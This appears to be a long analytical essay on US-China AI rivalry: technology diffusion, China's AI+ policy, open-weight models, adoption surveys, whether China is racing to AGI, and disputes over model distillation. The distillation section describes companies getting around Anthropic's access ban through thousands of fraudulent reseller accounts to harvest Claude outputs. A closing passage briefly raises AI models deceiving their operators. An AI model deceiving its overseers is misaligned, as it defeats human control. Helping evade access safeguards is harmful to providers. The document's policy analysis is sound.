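All these writers assume that a country can gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the fullest case for this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, on which Klaassen and McDonald rely. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry but do so slowly, because companies have to rebuild factories, change how people work and train large numbers of engineers. The country with the most brilliant inventors may therefore fall behind one with many competent people who can put inventions to use.

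Ding's historical cases include the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemistry. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine-based manufacturing through many American industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in several branches of electronics, but the United States gained more from computers because it adopted them across more of its economy.

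Diffusion can outweigh a better model. Suppose the leader's AI cuts costs by 10 percent in the fifth of the economy that uses it, which saves the country 2 percent overall. The follower's AI cuts costs by only 8 percent, but two-fifths of the economy uses it, so that country saves 3.2 percent. To match this without wider use, the leader would need AI that cuts costs by 16 percent, twice as much as the follower's. A model that is a few months ahead is rarely twice as useful for ordinary office or factory work.

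By the same calculation, the argument fails if a more advanced model can do something that weaker models cannot do at all, such as design a new weapon or greatly speed up AI research. A single laboratory or ministry could then gain an enormous advantage, and it would hardly matter how many factories used AI. Ding's cases involve technologies that took decades to spread and did not improve themselves. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will be different, and history cannot show that they are wrong.

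People who agree that diffusion is important disagree about which country is better at it. Huang considers it China's strength. Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so people who judge its power by counting patents and papers overrate it. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), describes a problem that fits Ding's view. State universities and institutes, rather than company laboratories, produce a much greater share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and their researchers often have little contact with the businesses that could sell their discoveries. Murphy reads the latest five-year plan as an admission that the problem is getting worse.

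### The AI+ policy

The Chinese government's main policy for spreading AI is called "AI+" or "AI Plus". According to Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, it first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024. In August 2025, the State Council set out the details in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

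The State Council set a target for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy". The two percentage targets may not mean much, because the State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, household appliances and wearable gadgets. If buying a new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could come close to the targets through ordinary upgrades, without any factory becoming more productive.

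A later plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, is more concrete. In it, the Chinese government promises to select 1,000 companies as examples for others and to build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

Contrary to Huang's advice to leave invention to others, the State Council wanted AI to speed up scientific discovery "from zero to one" as well as its application "from 1 to N", and called for basic research on AI and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues both lines of work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes an emphasis on deploying AI broadly as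 a general-purpose technology, rather than only on frontier innovation. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, published by the German research institute MERICS, adds that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and warns that embracing it so completely does not guarantee success.

### Open weights and the two feedback loops

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme. Sixteen months later, one of its own analysts wrote that China seemed to be taking a different approach. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China expects to gain leadership in AI "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration", and explains this with two feedback loops.

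In one loop, a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, developers around the world download it, and some of them publish improved or specialised versions. Other companies build on these, and the better models attract more users. In late 2025, for example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small model for describing videos, which ByteDance had adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By the end of the year, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, more than of any Western model family. The number of Chinese open models that Epoch AI tracks rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The American number rose from 213 to 622 and remained higher, but people downloaded the Chinese models more.

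The other loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A company uses a model in its operations, collects data that isn't available on the internet, and uses that data to improve the model. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras feed an AI system that checks quality. Repair rates fell by 20 percent, which saved more than 1 million yuan, or $140,000, a year.

A small model is enough for a factory to inspect parts. The factory can take a free Qwen model, train it on pictures of its own products, and run it on a cheap computer beside the production line. Export controls do little to prevent this because they restrict the most powerful chips. Luong concludes that the United States could hold back China's largest models and still fail to stop China from gaining an advantage in industry.

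Open weights are also a way to win customers. Chan explains that Chinese companies give models away to build a community of users, then charge for integration and support. Those that sell access keep prices low. In January 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and both scored the same on one widely used index. Airbnb, an American company, runs much of its customer service on Qwen because it is good, fast and cheap.

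A company that publishes an open model doesn't see how people use it unless they publish their own versions, while OpenAI can observe how people use ChatGPT. Closed American models therefore have their own feedback loop, which may produce more useful data. Downloads of open models measure developers' interest, not economic value.

The factory loop depends on data passing between companies, but pictures of one factory's parts are of little use to a factory that makes something else. Luong acknowledges that Chinese data is hard to combine. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, described it in *People's Daily* in 2025 as "fragmented and scattered", and strict rules limit the sharing of personal data. A saving of $140,000 a year is also tiny for a large factory. Thousands of such savings would add up to a meaningful but ordinary gain in productivity, and showing that they compound into a lasting lead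 in AI would take more evidence.

### What the adoption figures show

If China's strategy is working, Chinese people and companies should be using AI more than Americans do. The surveys CSIS collected give conflicting results. Cloud computing figures from a Chinese government-backed institute, which Kendra Schaefer cites in DigiChina's forum, show the United States ahead.

| Source of the figures | What it measures | China | United States |
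|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI, all respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Regular use for work | 25% | 15% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use both for work and privately | 31% | 42% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
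| CAICT, cited in 2026 | Use of cloud computing | about 28% | about 60% |

Surveys of AI use can put either country ahead, depending on which figure is chosen. The SAS survey is usually cited as evidence that China leads, but it also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. McKinsey's figures for regular use at work seem to favour China too, but they may leave out people who also use AI privately. If so, including them brings the totals to 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America.

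Microsoft estimates that a much larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China. Because China has so many more people, the estimate still implies about 150 million users there and 58 million in the United States. Total users matter to a company that wants customers or data, while the share of people matters more for the productivity of the whole economy. Microsoft bases the estimate on data from its own products and adjusts for its market share, which is harder to do well in China, where most people use other companies' AI.

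Cloud computing matters because companies usually get AI through it. Schaefer writes that Chinese state firms and agencies have tended to keep their own servers, so many small data centres compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

Factory robots are the best evidence for a Chinese lead, since China has more than five times as many as the United States. It also has far more factory workers, about 105 million compared with 13 million, according to the Stimson Center. By these figures, China has about 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States has 303. Klaassen and McDonald write that China has passed Germany and Japan in robots per worker, so they must be using a much narrower count of workers. In addition, many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

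None of these figures measures what people gain from AI. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that found no measurable effect on profit or loss in 95 percent of American AI deployments, but they give no similar figure for China, where the share may be just as high. The newest survey dates from November 2025, and all the surveys found adoption growing quickly, so the figures may already be out of date. They give little support to a confident claim that China leads in diffusion, and CSIS also doubts that it does. China could still lead in particular industries, such as ports or electric cars, because national averages would hide such a lead.

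### Whether America fits the description

American companies fit the description better than the American government does. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion by one estimate that Luong cites and up to $98 billion by another. Much of the American spending is a bet on ever more capable models.

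Officials in the Trump administration have been less interested in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the president's AI chief, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. His goal was diffusion, which is close to what Chinese companies want for their open models.

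Chorzempa finds the two governments' plans strikingly similar. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models. The main difference he sees is the role of the state. Washington wants to remove regulations, while Beijing wants to organise the supply of chips, computing power and data.

### Whether China thinks it is racing

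Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, that the leadership had not made it a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

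Ó hÉigeartaigh regards the race story as largely a Western fiction, mainly because it assumes that China is already pursuing a decisive lead in AI. Yet in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

Transformer's article adds that the AI+ policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence and that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. The article's author wrote a longer paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two accounts are not independent. But the policy is open to anyone to check, and its contents fit both accounts.

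Several writers in Chinese publications and institutions reject the race metaphor outright. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beyond the AI Race*, objects that AI depends on research and supply chains that cross borders, that racing rewards speed over safety, and that it makes each government see even the other's precautions as threats. Xiao worries especially that if an AI system fails during a crisis, the other country may mistake the failure for an attack and have very little time to find out. In the state magazine Beijing Review, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná writes in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) that the language of a race is "not politically neutral", because American companies use it to argue for investment and light regulation. He describes a spiral in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then alarms Washington, which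 adds more restrictions. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* is much angrier in tone and compares American policy to the Cold War embargo on technology for socialist countries.

These writers object to how Americans describe the contest, but they don't claim China is indifferent to the result. Xiao writes that the two countries need not abandon competition, and Paraná calls the rivalry real.

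Chinese planners do write about rivalry. The government wants to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", according to EUCLERA's English version of the five-year plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Chorzempa quotes this phrase to show how much the Chinese and American AI plans have in common. In the plan, it comes at the end of a survey of the whole economy, among remarks on weak demand, local debt and an ageing population. The phrase is good evidence that Beijing sees itself in a hard contest with other powers, but it is not specifically about AI.

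The plan has one phrase about general AI, which says the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" while encouraging several technologies, including robots and swarm intelligence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as remarkable that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

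People also disagree about the translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AI that is general in its uses, without implying that it equals or surpasses people. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, when few people anywhere expected AGI soon. If it meant general-purpose AI then, the same words in 2026 are weak evidence of a new goal. Someone else answered that its inclusion in a five-year plan still matters, because officials' promotions often depend on what is in these plans. Even so, the instruction is to explore the technology, which is much weaker than an instruction to get there first.

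The clearest statements of ambition come from companies. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and the leaders of Zhipu have also said they want to build it, though they have had much less money to do so. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Chinese state media also write about leadership, but they usually mean leadership in using AI. Yan (2026) calls China a future "global pacesetter in building an intelligent society" in the China Daily piece *15th Five-Year Plan*.

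### Words and actions as evidence

Public statements are poor evidence of what a government wants when it would say the same thing in either case. A China that was secretly racing to AGI would have good reason to deny it, since the denial might persuade Washington to relax its export controls. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing. A racing government would issue denials with a probability of 80 percent, and one that wasn't racing with a probability of 95 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that China is racing after a denial is

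(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

The denial barely changes the probability that the government is racing. An action that would set back a racing government is more informative. Suppose a racing government would turn away advanced foreign chips with a probability of only 20 percent, and a government with other priorities would do so with a probability of 60 percent. Seeing a government turn them away would then lower the probability that it is racing from 30 percent to about 13 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the difference between a statement that is easy to make and an action that would set back a racing government doesn't depend on them.

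Chan reports that after Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. This is evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, because leaders who thought AGI was two years away and would decide everything would have bought every chip they could get. But the decision is consistent with a long contest, since leaders preparing for decades of rivalry might well accept a delay to become independent of American suppliers.

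China also publishes its best models, which suggests that the two countries have different goals, because a country racing for a decisive lead would not give its rival the results. But a country that is behind gives away less by publishing than a leader would. China's domestic plans are better evidence of its goals than essays in English, because officials have to act on the plans. Those plans contain much more about applying AI than about AGI.

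It is harder to tell whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it has few chips, and Luong calls this an open question. The State Council wants very large computing clusters, and Moonshot AI chose to build a model as large as Kimi K3. Both suggest that China would do more scaling if it could. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's goals could move closer to America's as Chinese chip factories improve. They could also change quickly if Chinese leaders became convinced, as Aschenbrenner expected, that an intelligence explosion was under way in American laboratories.

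China may refuse to slow down even if it isn't racing. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, written just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Rapley reports that Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does, but does not intend to hold back its own progress because Americans fear runaway AI. Its answer is that Americans are welcome to restrain their own. An American president who accepted that China had no plan to reach AGI first would have less reason to hurry, but would still need to negotiate to get both countries to stop.

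## Knowledge as a national asset, and which political system produces it

Both governments treat knowledge about AI as something a nation can own. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of "stealing proprietary US technology". But if Moonshot learned from Anthropic's models, as Kratsios believed, Anthropic still had the knowledge it had before. Whether a country can own knowledge and lose it to another depends on the kind of knowledge.

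### What a country can keep to itself

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. The main ingredients of AI differ in both respects.

| | Does one country's use leave less for another? | Can the holder keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Mostly, though smugglers get some through |
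| Trained weights (a model's parameters) | No | Yes while they are secret, but not after publication |
| Published methods | No | No |
| Unwritten skill | No, but teaching it takes an expert's time | For a while, because it is hard to learn from a distance |
| People | Yes, since a researcher usually works for one laboratory at a time | Partly, through pay, visas and limits on leaving |

Chips are the part of AI most like ordinary property, so they are the easiest for a government to control. Weights are a file, so a thief could copy Claude's without removing the original, and the copy would work just as well on suitable chips. When DeepSeek published R1's weights, it permanently gave up the power to decide who used them.

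Methods can spread even when their inventors reveal little. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But much of what a laboratory knows is never written down, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, which they would not need to do if they could copy what the leaders had learned.

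This kind of skill moves when people do. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A government can also drive skilled people away. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communism. Qian left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

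Politicians sometimes talk about knowledge as if it were a raw material. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center, written several years before ChatGPT, called information the world's "most consequential and contested geopolitical resource". It cites Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's belief that whoever acquired and controlled data would attain hegemony, and the common saying that data is the new oil. Oil is a poor comparison because one country's use of data doesn't stop another from using the same data.

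If two countries know the same method, both may be better off, but neither gains an advantage over the other. A government will therefore treat copying as a loss if it cares mainly about its position relative to other countries, but it has much less reason to if it cares mainly about its people's health or income.

### Strange's idea of structural power

In her 1988 book *States and Markets*, the British political economist Susan Strange treated control over knowledge as a source of what she called structural power. A country has this power if it shapes the conditions in which other countries, companies and scientists have to operate, and it can then often get its way without threatening anyone. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes Strange's list of the four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit, and "knowledge, beliefs and ideas".

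American companies decide who may use the strongest closed models, even though the United States doesn't own the knowledge of how to build a language model. They also generally forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A developer in Jakarta has to follow such rules but had no say in them. China gains some of the same power when foreign developers build on Alibaba's Qwen, but it is weaker, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever Alibaba or Beijing later decides.

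In *The New Knowledge*, Haggart and Tusikov argue that control over knowledge, especially data and intellectual property, has become a goal in itself for companies and governments. Haggart and Germain (2025) make the case for reviving Strange's framework in *Strangely inspired*, but acknowledge that it is out of fashion among scholars of the world economy. The framework is also so broad that it can seem to explain almost anything. It covers patents, universities and religious belief, and Revell (2006) applied it to the ancient world in *Supplement to States and Markets*. It is more useful when combined with a test of whether companies shut out of American models can easily get the same abilities some other way. If they can, control over access gives the United States little power.

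### How distillation passes on ability

Distillation is the closest thing to such a test, because a company that distills a model gets some of its abilities without seeing its weights. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word originally had a narrower meaning.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the stronger model, or teacher, gives one word 70 percent, another 20 percent and a third 10 percent. In the original method, which dates from 2015, the weaker model, or student, sees all these numbers. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

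−Σ p × log q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and Σ means adding up the results for all the words. The total is lowest when the two models' probabilities match.

An outside customer can't do this, because companies don't reveal all the probabilities. The customer sees only the word the teacher picked and trains the student to reduce −log q for that word. If the teacher answered the same question many times, it would pick the first word about 70 percent of the time and the second about 20 percent, so the average of −log q would approach the same total. In principle, a student can learn the same thing from answers alone, but it needs many more of them.

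Worked solutions are especially valuable for reasoning. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1, rewards answers that score above the average of their group. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains even one success is about 0.16 percent, so the model learns nothing from nearly every group. If training on a stronger model's solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent, and the model can then improve by trial and error.

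*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation is very good at providing this kind of start, but argues that people have oversold its effect on Chinese progress. After that, a model has to write its own answers and learn from their scores, and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert points out that writing these answers takes most of the compute at this stage, so a company short of chips is still at a disadvantage.

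The student model's size also affects its performance. Epoch AI compares R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a company come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. By the formula used earlier for a follower's lag, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 12.6 months behind if effective compute grows ninefold a year. If distillation let that company manage with a third of the compute it would otherwise need, the lag would fall to 6.6 months, which is close to the gap AI testers have measured in cybersecurity. Distillation could therefore explain much of why Chinese models are better than their makers' chip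 supplies suggest, but so could rented chips or good engineering.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the most detailed public accusations, against three Chinese companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), from the American policy group SCSP, adds a later accusation against Alibaba.

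| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

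Anthropic says the three companies it named in February got around its ban on Chinese customers through services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

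These details are hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. It also has an interest in the matter, because it sells the models in question and has long supported export controls. It argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are.

Lambert estimated that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the roughly 20 billion that an open model Lambert worked on used for a similar purpose. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. At 25,000 tokens each, though, they would come to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion or so that Epoch AI says were enough to distill R1. A campaign of that size could therefore help a company without its own reasoning model, but DeepSeek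 already had one.

The American government has made much stronger claims. In April 2026 Kratsios wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint warning in September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI, CyberScoop reported. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

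Distillation is probably not the core of the strategy. SCSP, which favours a firm response, acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and that test scores can't show how much of their progress comes from distillation. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, thinks only some Chinese companies rely on it. Xu thinks cutting them off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than giants such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

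Chinese companies have answered some of the accusations. DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed its R1 paper for the journal Nature that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). It accepted that the model R1 was built on had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said those pages included a "significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, which means one model can learn from another without anyone planning it.

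Kratsios said that Kimi K3 drew on Anthropic's Fable 5. In Moonshot's best-known reply, an employee joked that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July. This is a good reply to the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training or learned from earlier versions of Claude.

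### Theft or learning

Suppose a company opens an account under a false name, asks Claude to solve 100,000 problems, and trains its own model on the answers. People who call this theft emphasise the false name and the loss of Anthropic's lead, while those who call it learning emphasise the training itself, which is much the same as training on textbooks. The Chinese verb *toushi* covers both views. It combines the characters for "steal" and "teacher", and means to learn a master's craft in secret. The verb appears in the headline of 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a financial news item on the K3 dispute.

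The law doesn't clearly support either word. AI experts quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* admits that courts have not settled whether such answers can be trade secrets, and suggests that unauthorised access to a computer may be a better charge. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting reasoning models from distillation, cites a bill in Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

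American companies distill too. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk said "Partly." Lambert reports this in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) and adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models. China's Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of a double standard and calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. American laboratories also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and many of the writers have sued.

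Just Security answers the charge of hypocrisy by pointing to the fraudulent accounts and the risk that Chinese companies will pass what they learn to the army. It adds that writers can sue American companies in American courts. SCSP also treats authorisation as the key difference. Lambert would call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", so that people don't start to see all distillation as a crime.

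Authorisation is a better dividing line than nationality, because it applies to Musk's company as well as to Moonshot. But the seller decides what to authorise, which is an example of what Strange meant by structural power. If American companies may learn from the whole web and from open Chinese models, while nobody may learn from American models, the rules favour whoever already leads. Chinese companies would probably want similar rules if they took the lead.

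The word used to describe distillation also affects the remedy. Just Security treats it as an attack on national security and proposes that Washington respond in phases, first restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then limiting their use of American cloud computing and punishing individuals, and finally freezing the companies out of the American financial system. If distillation is mainly a breach of contract, the natural remedies are better security and lawsuits. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will frighten Chinese laboratories. China has promised countermeasures, which Just Security says could include limits on exports of critical minerals.

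Lambert relays Xu's argument that it may be wiser to let some distillation continue, because companies that depend on copying American models may never learn the techniques needed to overtake them. Cutting them off could widen the United States' lead for a while but create a stronger competitor later. However, a distilled model doesn't always stay behind the model it learned from. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger model Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good internal distillation.

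### Whether open societies produce more knowledge

People who talk about stolen technology usually assume that one country creates knowledge and the other takes it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, connected this assumption to politics in a 2021 article for Project Syndicate. He placed AI within a "contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism" and accused China of a central plan to extract AI knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment and investment.

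Advocates of open societies argue that research advances when people find one another's mistakes, and that people do this more readily when they can contradict a superior or an official theory without losing their jobs. They also assume that the best researchers can choose where to live and prefer to live in freedom. If so, an open society should attract more people with good ideas and discard bad ideas faster.

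Soviet biology is an example of what can go wrong without such freedom. Under Stalin, the government backed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity and dismissed or imprisoned geneticists who disagreed. But it gave physicists much more freedom, because it wanted nuclear weapons. A dictatorship can do excellent science where its leaders care more about results than doctrine, and this seems to be true of most AI research in China. Chinese laboratories often publish their methods and model weights, which lets outsiders find their mistakes. The leading American laboratories keep far more secret, although they work in a freer country.

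The premise about talent has better support, since so many Chinese researchers stay in the United States. But high salaries may explain this as well as freedom does, and American politics can make the country less attractive. In *Knowledge and Power* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), Michael Miklaucic, a retired fellow of America's National Defense University, credits American universities and laboratories with sustaining the country's dominance for 80 years. He thinks the United States now threatens this advantage more than its adversaries do. The Trump administration has attacked leading universities and proposed drastic cuts to NASA and the National Science Foundation, and the Defense Department's Minerva programme for social science has closed.

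Miklaucic writes that many leading scientists have left but doesn't say how many. The proposed cuts may not become law, and companies pay for most work on frontier models, so the effect on AI may take years to appear. Still, an elected government made these decisions. Whatever advantage open societies have comes from independent universities and the freedom to criticise, and elections don't guarantee either.

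### Whether a party-state can mobilise more

The opposite argument is that a one-party state can choose a goal, direct money and companies towards it, and keep going for decades. This works only if leaders choose well, officials and companies follow them, and the gains exceed the waste. China has installed power stations and factory robots on a huge scale, but the surveys of AI use don't show that it has spread AI through its economy faster than the United States.

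Democracies can mobilise too. Epoch AI describes American data centre construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. A democratic government ran both projects, and private companies are paying for most of the data centres.

A party-state can claim more of what its companies know. The Belfer Center describes a doctrine of "civil-military fusion", under which Chinese companies and universities must share technology with the armed forces. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But this power gives other governments a reason to keep Chinese companies out, and Chinese founders a reason to move abroad.

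Beijing's order that Meta give up Manus shows both the strength and the drawback of state control. The order stopped a company with Chinese roots from becoming American, even after it had moved to Singapore. It also gave the next founders a reason to leave earlier, before they had built anything Beijing would want to keep. Founders have another reason to leave because Anthropic and other American companies refuse to sell their best models in China.

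The United States and China both have enormous home markets, a great deal of capital and very many engineers, and these seem to matter at least as much to their lead in AI as their political systems do. Britain, France and Japan are also open societies with excellent scientists, but none has an AI industry to match America's or China's. Most other one-party states have no frontier laboratory. The American lead has also shrunk and grown again within two years, faster than either political system changed.

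### Who can govern powerful AI

Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, makes a different argument for central authority. *Why China Will Rule AI*, published in September 2026, is mainly about which country can control AI once it exists. It begins with the writer Moisés Naím's observation that power has become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose. Gardels thinks this is true in the West but not in China, where the Communist Party's authority remains intact.

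Gardels lists the people in the West who might restrain AI and finds that none of them can. Warnings from scientists and the Pope have no effect. Legislators are slow and don't understand the technology. When the heads of AI companies ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to keep out competitors. Trump dismisses the worries as a hoax. Gardels hopes, at most, that the companies will slow down voluntarily.

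China's government, by contrast, is willing to act. In an article quoted by Gardels, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to fabricate rumours and wage "cognitive war", that new American models made cyberattacks easier, and that AI increased the risk of espionage. Gardels concludes that in China, aligning AI with human wishes means aligning it with the Party, which will resist any threat that superintelligent machines pose to its dominance.

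This argument holds only if controlling powerful AI requires a single strong authority, the West lacks one, and the Party uses its own against the right dangers. The second premise is too strong. According to Chen and Li, Washington used export controls in 2026 to temporarily limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, so an American government can restrain a leading AI company when it wants to. But the same article also offers some support for Gardels. It cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test the company's newest model before launch, as can happen when testing is voluntary.

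The third premise is doubtful for a reason that Gardels mentions. Chinese propaganda dismisses Western warnings about losing control of AI as "fear-mongering", and most of Chen's list concerns rumours, spies and hackers. A government that is very good at making models avoid forbidden subjects may not know how to stop them from deceiving their operators. The Party may also learn of accidents late, because officials who fear punishment have a reason to hide them. Companies in a democracy hide accidents too, but journalists, courts and rival politicians have more freedom to expose them.

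Authority is also not enough to control the technology if nobody knows how. The Party could order every Chinese company to stop training larger models, which would be an advantage if stopping were the right decision, but ordering researchers to discover a reliable method of alignment by a certain date wouldn't ensure that they did.

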